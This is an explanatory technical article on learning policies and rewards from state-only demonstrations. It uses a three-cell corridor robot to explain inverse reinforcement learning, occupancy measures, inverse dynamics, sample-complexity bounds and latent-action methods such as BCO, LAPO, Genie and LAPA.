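# Learning Rewards and Policies from Demonstrations Without Actions

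## Learning from behaviour when the actions are not recorded

In imitation learning, an agent learns a task from examples of an expert doing it, rather than from a reward that a programmer wrote. The examples usually record both the situations the expert met and the actions the expert took. Imitation from observation is the harder version, in which the learner has state-only demonstrations, such as video frames or a log of positions, with no record of the expert's actions. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) can use either kind of record, but its aim is to infer the expert's goal as a reward function that scores situations or moves.

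Many demonstrations exist only as video, which shows what happened but not the control signals behind it. *Behavioral Cloning from Observation* (Torabi, Warnell and Stone, 2018) gives the example of tutor
 videos on YouTube, and footage of an animal or of somebody else's robot has the same gap. Actions can be collected deliberately. *Learning from Observation* (Burnwal, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a person pushing a robot's arm through a task while the robot logs its own joint angles and torques, but this requires someone next to the robot for every demonstration. Sometimes a record of the actions would also be useless to the learner. A gripper with two motors cannot execute human muscle commands, and a robot with a low speed limit cannot reproduce a fast robot's run by issuing the same commands.

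### A robot in a corridor

We can define the basic terms with a small example. A robot moves along a corridor of three cells, numbered 1 to 3 from left to right, with a charger in cell 3. The robot's *state* is the cell it is in. Its *actions* are left, right and stay, and driving into an end wall leaves it where it was. The *dynamics* are the probabilities of the next state given the current state and action. Here they are all 0 or 1, but on a slippery floor, "right" might fail one time in ten. A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state.

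The *reward* is 1 for every step the robot begins on the charger and 0 otherwise. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t, where the *discount factor* γ is a number between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a robot that starts in cell 1 and drives straight to the charger gets no reward for two steps, then 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 8.1. No other policy does better, so this one is *optimal*. The states, actions, dynamics, reward and discount factor together form a Markov decision process, the standard model in this field.

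Suppose the expert drives straight to the charger and parks. The full demonstration is "1, right, 2, right, 3, stay, 3", and the state-only version is "1, 2, 3, 3".

### Copying the policy or inferring the reward

*Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) separates learning "how" an expert solves a task from learning "why" the expert behaves that way. The simplest way to learn the "how" is behavioural cloning, which treats the demonstrations as a labelled dataset and fits a policy that predicts the expert's action in each state. It needs no practice in the environment, but a small error takes the learner into a state that no demonstration covered, where its next prediction is worse.

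IRL tries to recover the reward behind the behaviour, mainly because a reward transfers to new conditions better than a policy does. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, called the reward function the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". In the corridor, suppose a technician swaps the robot's motor wires, so that "right" now drives it left. The cloned policy still issues "right" in cells 1 and 2, so it will push the robot against the wrong wall forever. The reward for being on the charger is still valid, and a robot that retrains on it will find its way there. Arora and Doshi (2018) follow Russell in making the same argument in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, noting that even a change in how noisy the transitions are can ruin a learned policy while leaving the reward intact.

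The argument depends on the unstated assumption that the learner found the right reward. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell already treated this as a key issue, because many rewards make the same behaviour optimal. A reward of zero everywhere, for example, makes every policy optimal, so it is consistent with any demonstration. They proposed preferring rewards under which the expert's policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin. This is a sensible heuristic for choosing among the candidates, but it does not guarantee that the chosen reward is the expert's.

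### Experts who are only roughly optimal

Real experts also make mistakes. If the model of the expert allows only optimal actions, a single pointless detour in the recording has probability zero, and no sensible reward fits. The usual fix is to assume a *soft-optimal* expert, who maximises reward plus a bonus for entropy, meaning for keeping the choice of action random. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive the resulting policy:

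π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a) − V(s)), or more briefly π(a|s) ∝ exp Q(s,a),

where

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[V(s′)] and V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s,a).

Q(s,a) is the value of taking action a now and acting soft-optimally afterwards, and s′ is the next state. V(s) uses a smoothed maximum over actions instead of the ordinary one. If the Q-values in cell 2 were 2 for right, 1 for stay and 0 for left, the robot would choose them with probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%. If the gaps were ten times as wide, it would go right more than 99.99% of the time. Under this model, how often an expert makes a mistake therefore indicates how much value the expert would lose by making it, which can't be learned from a perfectly optimal expert.

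It matters that this Q is the soft one. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) compares its model with earlier ones that exponentiated the ordinary Q-value, the value of acting perfectly from then on. If three equally good routes lead from A to B, and two of them share their first road and split later, the earlier models give the separate route 50% and the other two 25% each because of where the fork lies. The maximum-entropy model gives each route a third. In the soft equations (without discounting), V provides the correction because it is higher by log 2 at a fork with two equally good exits. The gain on real taxi trips was modest. The maximum-entropy model's most likely routes shared 78.8% of their distance with drivers' routes, against 77.3% for the earlier type of model and 72.4% for predicting the fastest route.

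### Potential shaping

Some of the ambiguity in rewards is harmless, at least while the environment stays the same. For example, *potential shaping* adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for every move from s to s′, where the "potential" Φ can be any function of the state. If Φ is 0, 5 and 10 in cells 1, 2 and 3, the corridor's rewards change as follows.

| Move | Original reward | Added by shaping | New reward |
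|---|---|---|---|
| 1 → 2 | 0 | 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 2 → 3 | 0 | 0.9 × 10 − 5 = 4 | 4 |
| 3 → 3 | 1 | 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1 | 0 |
| 2 → 1 | 0 | 0.9 × 0 − 5 = −5 | −5 |

The best behaviour is the same under the new reward, even though that reward gives nothing for sitting on the charger and a lot for travelling right. From cell 2, the value of driving straight to the charger falls from 9 to 4, and the value of going back to cell 1 first falls from 7.29 to 2.29. Every plan that starts in cell 2 loses exactly 5, the potential of that cell, so the ranking of these plans cannot change. The soft-optimal policy does not change either, because Q(s,a) and V(s) both fall by Φ(s) and the formula uses only their difference.

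Ng, Harada and Russell proved the general result in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999). They also showed that, without further assumptions about the environment, the only other transformations guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy are positive linear rescalings. Rescaling does not preserve the soft-optimal policy, as the example with wider gaps shows. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the analysis to the full set of transformations that preserve optimal policies.

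### Occupancy measures

Many methods compare an expert with a learner by what each visits and how often. An *occupancy measure* counts these visits, discounting later ones and multiplying by 1 − γ so that the total is 1. The three forms in the table differ in what they count. P(sₜ = s) is the probability of being in state s at time t, and T(s′|s,a) is the dynamics.

| Occupancy measure | Definition | The corridor expert, γ = 0.9 |
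|---|---|---|
| State | μ(s) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γ^t P(sₜ = s) | cell 1: 0.10; cell 2: 0.09; cell 3: 0.81 |
| State-action | μ(s,a) = μ(s) π(a\|s) | (1, right): 0.10; (2, right): 0.09; (3, stay): 0.81 |
| State transition | μ(s,s′) = Σₐ μ(s,a) T(s′\|s,a) | 1 → 2: 0.10; 2 → 3: 0.09; 3 → 3: 0.81 |

The numbers are identical here only because the expert never varies its route. In general, the three measures carry different amounts of information. The state-action measure determines the policy. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, use the fact that each valid measure corresponds to exactly one policy, which can be recovered by dividing μ(s,a) by μ(s). The transition measure does not always determine the policy, because an expert that parked by pressing "right" against the end wall would produce the same 3 → 3 transitions as one that chose "stay". Torabi, Warnell and Stone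 (2019), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation*, accept this loss on the grounds that an imitator should have the same effect on the world but need not issue the same commands.

The state occupancy measure is even weaker. Burnwal and colleagues give the example of an expert who moves clockwise around a circle and a learner who moves anticlockwise. Both visit every point equally often, so their state occupancies match despite their opposite behaviour.

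Occupancy also connects copying behaviour with inferring rewards. Ho and Ermon prove that if IRL may return any reward, with no penalty on complicated ones, then a policy trained on that reward has exactly the expert's state-action occupancy. They conclude that one can match the occupancy directly, without first inferring a reward. This works well when only the policy is needed, but not when the reward is meant to be reused elsewhere.

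### How a classifier estimates a ratio

A learner has samples from the expert and from its own behaviour, but no formula for the expert's occupancy measure. It can do without the formula by training a classifier, or *discriminator*, to tell the two sets of samples apart.

Let c(x) be the classifier's estimate of the probability that a sample x came from the expert, with both piles weighted equally. Write μᴱ for the expert's occupancy measure and μ^π for the learner's. Training maximises the average of log c(x) over expert samples plus the average of log(1 − c(x)) over the learner's. For any single x, the contribution to that total is

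μᴱ(x) log c(x) + μ^π(x) log(1 − c(x)).

Setting the derivative to zero gives c(x) = μᴱ(x) / (μᴱ(x) + μ^π(x)), and rearranging gives

log c(x) − log(1 − c(x)) = log(μᴱ(x) / μ^π(x)).

The learner can compute the left side, and the right side is the ratio it needs. Suppose that partway through training, the learner's occupancy for the move 2 → 3 is 0.03 and the expert's is 0.09. The ideal classifier outputs 0.75 for that move, and the log-ratio is log 3, or about 1.1. A move that the learner makes three times as often as the expert has a log-ratio of about −1.1.

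Using these scores as a reward encourages the learner to do more of what it does too rarely and less of what it does too much. Burnwal and colleagues show that maximising the discounted sum of the scores is equivalent to minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of mismatch) between the learner's occupancy and the expert's. The sample x can be a state-action pair, a single state or, as in generative adversarial imitation from observation, a transition.

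In practice, programmers alternate small updates to the classifier and the policy, so the ratio is only approximate. Once the learner matches the expert, the ideal classifier outputs 0.5 for everything they visit. The reward is then zero throughout and no longer distinguishes the charger from the far end of the corridor.

### Two meanings of "state-only"

The term "state-only" causes much confusion because people use it for both demonstrations and rewards. *State-only demonstrations* record the expert's states but not the actions. A *state-only reward*, R(s), depends only on the current state, while other rewards also depend on the action or the next state. Having state-only demonstrations does not imply that the reward is state-only, or vice versa.

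Ziebart and colleagues, for instance, learn a reward that is a weighted sum of features of each state, but their model treats a demonstration as a path of states and actions. Torabi and colleagues' adversarial method uses demonstrations without actions, and the cost function it learns (a reward with its sign flipped) scores pairs of successive states rather than single states. The shaped reward in the corridor also depends on more than the current state, since leaving cell 2 gives a reward of 4 in one direction and −5 in the other, but a recording of the states is enough to compute it.

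### History and current taxonomy

Ng and Russell set out algorithms for IRL in 2000. *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) used IRL to learn tasks from an expert whose reward is a weighted sum of known features. Ziebart and colleagues applied maximum entropy to IRL in 2008 and tested their method on over 100,000 miles of GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh. Ho and Ermon introduced their adversarial method in 2016, and adversarial IRL (AIRL) soon adapted the idea to recover rewards. For much of this time, researchers were also working on demonstrations without actions. *Recent Advances in Imitation Learning from Observation* (Torabi, Warnell and Stone, 2019) traces this work back at least to 2002, when researchers had humanoid robots copy human arm movements. Deep networks later made it more feasible to learn from raw video. Several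 groups published deep methods for state-only data in 2017, and in 2018 Torabi, Warnell and Stone introduced both behavioural cloning from observation, which guesses the missing actions, and the adversarial method that classifies transitions. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis consider the rise of such methods one of the most significant recent trends in imitation learning.

The 2025 survey by Burnwal and colleagues sorts the field partly by how closely the expert resembles the learner. The easiest expert to learn from is identical to the learner, so the learner can in principle reproduce its exact trajectory. A *dynamically different* expert shares the learner's states and actions but not its dynamics. Even two robots of the same model can differ this way if one has a worn joint, a low battery or a heavier load. A *morphologically different* expert has a different body, as when a wheeled robot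 learns to navigate from a person on foot.

The viewpoint of the recording also matters. In first-person data, the expert's states are recorded in the same form as the learner's own. Third-person data, usually images from an outside camera, are much easier to obtain, but the learner must first work out how what they show corresponds to its own states.

Some datasets contain a single expert, others mix good and bad performers or different skills, and some add recordings of unrelated tasks to help match the demonstrator's body to the learner's. A learner that cannot practise in the environment also needs logs of its own past behaviour that include the actions, because the expert's recordings don't show what the learner's motor commands do.

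## What a sequence of states leaves out

To guess which action caused a recorded move from s to s′, a learner can use the *inverse dynamics*, the probabilities of the action given the current and next state. Bayes' rule gives them as

μ(a|s,s′) = T(s′|s,a) π(a|s) / Σ_b T(s′|s,b) π(b|s),

where the sum runs over all available actions b. The policy π appears on the right, so the inverse dynamics depend on who is acting as well as on the environment.

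### Splitting the mismatch in two

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between distributions p and q is the average of log(p(x)/q(x)) over samples x from p. It is never negative, and it is zero only when p and q are identical. We can apply it to triples (s,a,s′), comparing how often the learner and the expert go through each one. The frequency of a triple is the frequency of its transition times the inverse dynamics, μ(s,s′) μ(a|s,s′). The log-ratio of learner to expert therefore splits into a sum:

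log [μ^π(s,a,s′) / μᴱ(s,a,s′)] = log [μ^π(s,s′) / μᴱ(s,s′)] + log [μ^π(a|s,s′) / μᴱ(a|s,s′)].

Averaging over the learner's triples turns each term into a KL divergence. The left side also simplifies. A triple's frequency is equally μ(s,a) T(s′|s,a), and if the learner and the expert share the same dynamics, T cancels out of the ratio. This leaves

KL over (s,a) = KL over (s,s′) + average KL between the inverse dynamics.

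Yang, Ma and colleagues (2019) prove this result in *Imitation Learning from Observations by Minimizing Inverse Dynamics Disagreement* and call the last term the inverse dynamics disagreement. A learner that matches the expert's state-action pairs also matches the expert's transitions, but the converse holds only if the disagreement is zero.

Suppose an expert parked in cell 3 presses "stay" 90% of the time and "right", which the wall blocks, 10% of the time, while the learner presses each half the time. Both drive straight to the charger, so their transitions are identical. The move 3 → 3 makes up 0.81 of the occupancy. The inverse dynamics there differ by 0.5 log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51, so the state-action mismatch is 0.81 × 0.51 ≈ 0.41. None of this mismatch can be seen in a recording of the states.

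The disagreement vanishes when no two actions in a state can lead to the same next state, because s and s′ then identify the action, whatever the policy. Even a noisy environment can meet this condition. Determinism doesn't guarantee it, since two actions in the deterministic corridor produce 3 → 3.

Yang and colleagues use the decomposition to improve on plain transition matching. They cannot compute the disagreement, because it depends on actions they never see, but they prove that once the transitions match, it is at most a constant minus the entropy of the learner's state-action occupancy. Their method therefore rewards the learner for keeping that entropy high. This is a hedge and does not recover the missing information, because the entropy term does not depend on the expert's actions. In cell 3, it favours an even split between "stay" and "right" regardless of what the expert did.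 Their entropy estimate also requires the action and the next state to determine the previous state. Deterministic dynamics do not guarantee this, although Yang and colleagues treat it as a consequence of them: in the corridor, "right" leads to cell 3 from both cell 2 and cell 3.

They tested the idea in a grid world where they could vary how many actions produced the same step. With one action per step, adversarial imitation did equally well with and without the expert's actions. The gap between the two widened as they added actions, and their method performed between them. On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, transition matching scored −1,415, their method 2,800, and imitation with the expert's actions 5,509. The grid world is better evidence for the theory, because different motor torques will usually move a simulated robot differently. An entropy bonus also encourages exploration, so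 some of the gain on Ant may have little to do with ambiguous actions.

### A ring of three states

An expert who circles clockwise and a learner who circles anticlockwise have the same state occupancies but different transitions. The table shows this for a ring of three states, A, B and C, where each run is equally likely to start in any state.

| Policy | Occupancy of A, B and C | A→B, B→C, C→A | A→C, C→B, B→A |
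|---|---|---|---|
| Always clockwise | 1/3 each | 1/3 each | 0 |
| Always anticlockwise | 1/3 each | 0 | 1/3 each |
| Coin toss at every step | 1/3 each | 1/6 each | 1/6 each |

Any reward that depends only on the state gives these three policies the same average return, so a learner that matches only the state occupancy may learn any of them. A recording of the states preserves their order, and a single step from A to B is enough to show the direction, even without the actions. The learner loses this information only if it treats the recording as an unordered collection of states.

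Yang and colleagues checked how much this matters by training a classifier on single states instead of pairs. The single-state version did worse on Ant and on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner (about 2,900 against 3,960). It did no worse at balancing a pole on a cart.

### Actions with the same effect

Keeping the order of the states does not help when two actions have the same effect but different rewards. Suppose that pushing against the wall in cell 3 wastes energy and reduces the reward by 0.5 per step, while "stay" carries no penalty. An expert who starts in cell 1 and remains in cell 3 by choosing "stay" collects 8.1. A learner who remains there by choosing "right" produces exactly the same sequence of states but collects 4.05. More demonstrations won't help, because they all end 3, 3, 3 whichever action the expert used. Yang and colleagues give a more realistic example, a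 robotic hand with redundant joints, where countless combinations of forces produce the same change of pose.

Kidambi, Chang and Sun (2021) conclude in *MobILE* that, without further assumptions, states alone are not enough to learn to optimise a cost that depends on actions. Their analysis uses a cost that depends only on the state, and they note that it extends to costs on pairs of successive states. Guarantees for learning from state-only demonstrations generally depend on an additional assumption of this kind about the task.

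### Recovering a mix of actions from frequencies

When actions have random effects, one transition rarely identifies the action, but the frequencies of many transitions may still identify the policy. Suppose that the next state is either x or y. Action a leads to them with probabilities (0.8, 0.2), and action b with probabilities (0.3, 0.7). An expert who chooses a with probability p reaches x with probability

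0.8p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.5p.

If the expert reaches x 55% of the time, p must be one half, but the individual moves remain ambiguous. After a move to x, the probability that the action was a is only 73% (0.4/0.55).

Suppose there is also an action c with probabilities (0.55, 0.45). An expert who always chooses c also reaches x 55% of the time. So does one who chooses a and b a quarter of the time each and c the other half. Every mix with equal shares of a and b fits the recording, and no amount of such data will narrow down which mix the expert uses.

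The general condition concerns the vectors T(·|s,a), which list the next-state probabilities for each action in a state s. The expert's own next-state distribution is the average of these vectors with weights π(a|s). If two policies π and π′ produce the same average, then

Σₐ [π(a|s) − π′(a|s)] T(·|s,a) = 0.

When the vectors are *linearly independent*, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others, this equation forces every difference to be zero. The transitions then determine the policy in every state the expert visits, provided that the learner knows the dynamics. (Which rewards would explain that policy is a separate question.)

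When the vectors are dependent, there are numbers d(a), not all zero, for which Σₐ d(a) T(·|s,a) = 0. These numbers add up to zero because each vector sums to 1. Adding a small multiple of d to any policy that uses every action therefore gives a different policy with identical transitions. Three actions that lead to only two possible next states always fail the condition. Some experts' policies can still be recovered. In the three-action example, an expert who reaches x 80% of the time must always choose a.

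Linear independence is a weaker condition than requiring that no two actions can lead to the same next state. The stronger condition makes the inverse dynamics disagreement zero for any pair of policies. Under linear independence alone, the disagreement can be positive while the learner's transitions differ from the demonstrator's, but it is zero once they match exactly.

With a finite recording, the estimate of p also becomes less precise as the vectors get closer to being dependent. In the example with two actions, an error of 0.01 in the observed frequency shifts the estimate by 0.02. If b's probabilities were (0.78, 0.22), the same error would shift it by 0.5. When both actions are equally likely, estimating p with a standard error of 0.1 takes about 100 recorded visits to the state in the original example and about 41,000 in the modified one.

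### Why the learner has to practise

The learner usually doesn't know the dynamics. For the robot whose motor wires a technician has swapped, the expert's recording "1, 2, 3, 3" is the same whether the learner's wiring is normal or swapped, but "right" is the correct action in only one of these cases. A learner with only the recording can only guess. Theorists studying this problem therefore measure both how much expert data the learner needs and how much it needs to practice on its own.

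Sun, Vemula and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Efficient Imitation Learning from Observation Alone*, gave the first guarantee that does not depend on the number of distinct observations, which is enormous if the observations are images. Their algorithm, FAIL (Forward Adversarial Imitation Learning), learns a separate policy for each time step. To learn step h, the learner runs the policies it has already learned for the earlier steps, tries a random action and records the next observation. FAIL then picks the policy for step h that brings the learner's next observations closest to the expert's observations at step h + 1. It measures closeness by the largest difference in average score between the two sets of observations that any function in a set F of scoring functions produces.

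Sun and colleagues assume K possible actions, episodes of H steps and a cost that depends only on the final observation. They also assume that the set Π of candidate policies contains the expert's policy, and that F contains the expert's value function. With roughly

(HK/ε²) log(|Π||F|/δ)

practice trajectories, FAIL's expected cost exceeds the expert's by at most about H²ε + H²ε_be, with probability at least 1 − δ. The extra term ε_be, the inherent Bellman error, is large when F is too narrow to represent the expected next-step values of its own members. More data does not shrink it.

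A richer F can, but Sun and colleagues prove that an unlimited F is useless. If there are so many possible images that no two samples match, an unrestricted scoring function can separate even two batches of the expert's own recordings, so a perfect imitator looks as bad as a poor one. They also describe a version of FAIL that removes ε_be by starting from a set of candidate dynamics models, but its computation can grow exponentially with H.

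State-only recordings can still greatly reduce the number of trajectories a learner needs. Sun and colleagues construct a deterministic maze with H steps and two choices at every step, where a learner without demonstrations needs on the order of 2^H trajectories to find a near-optimal policy. With a single recording of the expert's states, it needs on the order of H, because it can try an action at each fork and check whether it arrived where the expert did. For 20 steps, this reduces the number of trajectories from roughly a million to a few dozen.

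Imitating an expert from states alone can also be harder than maximizing a reward. *Provably Efficient Third-Person Imitation from Offline Observation* (2020) gives an example in which states differ only through probabilities of 1/2 + ε and 1/2 − ε. An agent seeking reward would lose almost none by confusing these states, but an imitator that has to match the expert's distribution of states must tell them apart by repeated trials.

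Checking an action takes few tries in the maze because nothing there is random. Kidambi and colleagues study noisy outcomes by reducing imitation to a *bandit* problem, in which a machine has A levers and each pays out with its own unknown probability. The expert's recordings are long enough for the learner to know exactly how often the best lever pays, but they don't show which lever it is. They prove that over T rounds, any learner's total shortfall can be at least on the order of √(AT), even with unlimited demonstrations. Bringing the average shortfall down to ε therefore takes on the order of A/ε² rounds.

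When the demonstrations include actions, the error of behavioural cloning grows only with the square root of ln A, where A is the number of possible actions. Increasing A from 10 to 1,000, a factor of 100, only triples ln A. Kidambi and colleagues describe this difference as an exponential gap between learning with and without recorded actions. The comparison is slightly awkward because A affects how much the learner must practise, while ln A affects how many expert demonstrations it needs.

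How the learner explores also matters. In the bandit problem, a learner that usually pulls the lever that looks best so far and occasionally picks one at random has a total shortfall that grows as T^(2/3) over T pulls, when √T is achievable. MobILE explores more deliberately. It fits a model of the forward dynamics, which, unlike the inverse dynamics, do not depend on any policy. It then subtracts a bonus from the imitation cost wherever the model is uncertain. This reduces the penalty for straying from the expert's path, but only where the learner has something to find out.

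For an environment with S states, the best policy that MobILE finds in T rounds, using N expert samples, costs more than the expert's by at most about

H³S√A/√T + H√(ln|F|/N),

ignoring logarithmic factors. This holds for any such dynamics and for experts who act randomly, provided that F contains the true cost. In simulated control tasks, removing the bonus slowed learning or kept the learner from matching the expert.

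### Bounds from 2025

*Optimistically Optimistic Exploration for Provably Efficient Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Moulin, Neu and Viano, 2025) covers environments whose dynamics and rewards are linear in d known features. The learner sees only the features that determine the reward, which in the state-only case just identify the state. The paper's algorithm comes within ε of the expert after about d³H^(9/2) log A/ε² practice episodes and W²H²/ε² expert samples, where H now stands for 1/(1 − γ) and W limits the size of the reward's weights.

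*IL-SOAR* (Viel, Viano and Cevher, 2025) obtains the same 1/ε² rates for environments with finitely many states and actions, using an exploration method that also works with neural networks. Its learner keeps several separate estimates of future cost and acts on an optimistic combination of them, such as the lowest. The bound on the amount of practice grows as S⁴, where S is the number of states, so doubling S multiplies the bound by 16. Part of that growth comes from the proof, which rewrites every move as a chain of two-way branches and so squares the number of states.

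Moulin and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can improve on 1/ε² for either quantity. Even with unlimited demonstrations, some environments require on the order of dH²/ε² practice interactions. With unlimited practice, some still require W²H²/ε² expert samples, even if the expert is deterministic. Losing the actions makes this scaling worse. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) shows that when the data include actions, behavioural cloning of a deterministic expert has an expected shortfall of at most the order of SH²/N without any practice, where H is again the episode length. The number of demonstrations it needs therefore grows only as 1/ε, which at ε = 0.01 is a factor of 100 rather than 10,000.

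The proof for expert samples uses an environment with one good state and one bad state. The expert spends about 1/2 + ε of its time in the good one, so the learner has to work out which is which by counting, as one would detect a slightly biased coin. But the expert data in this result are single states sampled from the occupancy measure, not sequences. On the ring, the expert's direction could not be recovered from such samples at all. The bound on expert samples may therefore be too pessimistic for a learner with ordinary video, which preserves the order. That learner would still need practice, because an ordered recording doesn't include the actions either, and the lever argument of Kidambi and colleagues holds even with unlimited recordings of that kind.

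## Filling in the missing actions

If a learner can work out which actions an expert took, it can use ordinary behavioural cloning. In behavioural cloning from observation (BCO), developed by Torabi and colleagues, the learner first practises on its own to find out what its actions do, then uses what it learned to label the expert's recording with the missing actions.

### Behavioural cloning from observation

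BCO has five steps:

1. The learner acts at random and stores every move as a triple (s, a, s′).
2. It fits an inverse dynamics model p(a|s,s′) to the triples by maximum likelihood.
3. For each transition in the expert's recording, it takes the most probable action under the model as the label.
4. It clones the labelled recording, fitting a policy π(a|s) to the pairs of states and inferred actions.
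5. If more practice is possible, it runs the new policy for a while, adds the resulting triples to its data and returns to step 2.

In the corridor, a few minutes of random driving would cover every possible move. The learner would label both moves in "1, 2, 3" as "right". It would label the final 3 → 3 as either "stay" or "right", since both actions appear equally often with that transition in its own data.

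Without step 5, all the practice happens before the demonstration arrives, and one inverse model can serve many tasks. When Torabi and colleagues tested BCO on Reacher, a simulated arm that has to touch a target, they fitted the inverse model to the arm's own state and left out the target's position, so 5,000 practice steps were enough for any target. Balancing a pole took 1,000 steps, and the four-legged Ant took 500,000. Generative adversarial imitation learning needed at least 40 times as much practice to reach the same performance, even though it had the expert's actions. BCO nearly matched that method's final performance on Ant, but it did worse than its rivals on MountainCar, where a car has to climb out of a valley.

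### Where the labels go wrong

The MountainCar result probably reflects a weakness in step 1. The car has to rock back and forth to build up speed, and random pushing rarely gets it far up the slope. The inverse model has little or no data from the states the expert visits near the top, so its labels there are extrapolations. Step 5 helps because each new policy takes the learner closer to the expert's states, but the first policies have to be good enough to get there. Step 5 also gives up much of the reduction in practice steps. On Ant with 20 demonstrations, increasing the size of each extra round from 0.2% to 1% of the initial practice raised the total practice after the demonstration from 1.9 million steps to 9.7 million.

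Even with unlimited data, the labels can be wrong when outcomes are random, because the learner's inverse dynamics may differ from the expert's. In the earlier example, action a leads to x 80% of the time and action b leads to x 30% of the time, and both otherwise lead to y. A learner that tries both actions equally often will label every move to x as action a and every move to y as action b. If the expert always chooses b, 30% of its moves go to x, so the clone learns to choose action a 30% of the time. It then reaches x 45% of the time instead of 30%.

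More practice doesn't fix this. The learner now chooses b 70% of the time, but a is still the more likely cause of a move to x (0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, against 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21), so the labels never change. The frequencies in the recording determine the expert's policy exactly, but BCO doesn't use them because it labels each move with only the most likely action. If it kept the full probabilities and refit the model to fresh practice data each round, the clone would slowly converge to the expert's policy.

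Some later systems replace random practice with human labels. Video PreTraining (VPT, 2022) fits an inverse model to data that people have labelled with actions, then uses the model to label internet-scale video. In *Genie*, Bruce, Dennis and colleagues (2024) object that such labels are costly and may not generalise to other environments.

### Learning a code for each change

Another option is to leave the real actions until last. Edwards, Sahni and colleagues (2018), in *Imitating Latent Policies from Observation*, introduced a method called ILPO that learns most of the policy from the recording alone. It assumes that a small number of causes explain all the moves in the recording, and gives each one a code z, or *latent action*. A model G(s,z) predicts the change in state for each code. For every recorded move, training corrects only the prediction that came closest, by minimising

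min_z ‖(s′ − s) − G(s,z)‖².

In the corridor, one code would come to mean "one cell to the right" and another "no change". ILPO also learns a latent policy π(z|s) by adjusting the weights on the codes until the weighted average of their predictions matches the next state. The learner then briefly tries its real actions to find out which one produces the change each code stands for.

With 50,000 recorded states, ILPO matched the expert within 100 practice steps on two tasks, balancing a pole and swinging up a two-link arm, and beat BCO on both. In single levels of CoinRun, a platform game, it also beat BCO but fell short of the expert, and some runs learned nothing.

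The weighted average is a weak point because different latent policies can produce the same average. If an expert at a junction goes left half the time and right half the time, the average change is zero. A latent policy that always chooses "no change" fits this average as well as one that copies the expert. Schmidt and Jiang (2023), in *Learning to Act without Actions*, criticise the loss as ill-conditioned and replace it in their method, LAPO.

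LAPO trains an encoder and a decoder together. The encoder receives the current frame and the next one and outputs a code. The decoder receives the current frame and the code, and predicts the next frame. Training minimises the squared error of that prediction. If the code were large enough, the encoder could copy the whole next frame into it, so LAPO restricts its size. The code then has room only for what the decoder cannot get from the current frame. When the agent causes most of the change between frames, its action is a compact description of that missing information. LAPO also replaces each code with the nearest entry in a fixed list, which encourages the encoder to reuse the same codes in different situations.

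Once the codes are ready, LAPO trains a policy to predict them as if they were actions, and trains a small decoder to turn them into real actions. Schmidt and Jiang tested this on 16 video games, using about 8 million frames of expert play. With fewer than 256 labelled transitions, LAPO matched a reinforcement learner that had trained for 4 million steps. More labels helped only up to a point, probably because the same code can stand for different actions in different states. ILPO's policy collapsed on several games.

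The codes describe visible effects, so if an action takes half a second to show on screen, the latent policy will place it half a second late. When the view scrolls, the code also has to describe the new scenery, and Schmidt and Jiang found messier codes in such games.

### Genie and LAPA

Bruce and colleagues trained Genie on 30,000 hours of internet video from hundreds of platform games. Genie is mainly a world model, a network that generates the next frame of a game after a player chooses one of eight latent actions, but its encoder can also label new videos with latent actions. The team labelled recordings of an expert playing CoinRun, which was almost certainly not in the training data, and trained a policy to predict these labels from the frames. They used 200 expert samples with known actions to translate the latent actions into button presses. The resulting policy solved as many levels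 as one cloned from the expert's true actions. LAPO, by contrast, trained a separate encoder for each game.

*Latent Action Pretraining from Videos* (Ye, Jang and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to robots. Its system, LAPA, trains a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model to predict latent actions from an image and an instruction. It then replaces the output layer and fine-tunes the model on a small set of trajectories with real robot actions. The table gives the same model's success rates on familiar objects in a simulated block-pushing task after different kinds of pretraining.

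| Pretraining | Same setting, 1,000 labelled trajectories | Fine-tuned on one type of task, 7,000 labelled | From real video to the simulator, 1,000 labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.6% | 27.2% | 15.6% |
| Actions inferred as in VPT | 44.0% | 72.0% | 18.0% |
| Latent actions (LAPA) | 62.0% | 73.2% | 33.6% |
| True actions | 77.0% | 77.0% | 64.8% |

In the first column, there were 1,000 labelled trajectories and 181,000 unlabelled ones. Inferring real actions worked about as well as using latent actions when there were enough labels to train the inverse model, and did better on unfamiliar objects (60.8% against 54.8%). It barely helped when the video came from a different environment. The comparison across environments is noisy, with a standard error of 12.7 points on LAPA's score, but it is consistent with Bruce and colleagues' objection to inverse models.

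On a real robot arm, with 150 labelled trajectories for each of three tasks, LAPA averaged 50.1%. OpenVLA, a model of similar size pretrained on 970,000 robot demonstrations with their actions, averaged 43.9%. With only 54 trials per model, the six-point gap could easily be due to chance. The saving in computation is more convincing. LAPA's pretraining took 272 GPU-hours, while OpenVLA's took 21,500 on a chip that is two to three times slower. LAPA pretrained only on 220,000 videos of people handling objects still averaged 34.0%, compared with 21.2% without pretraining. LAPA's main weakness was precision. It reached for the right object more often than OpenVLA but tended to close the gripper too early.

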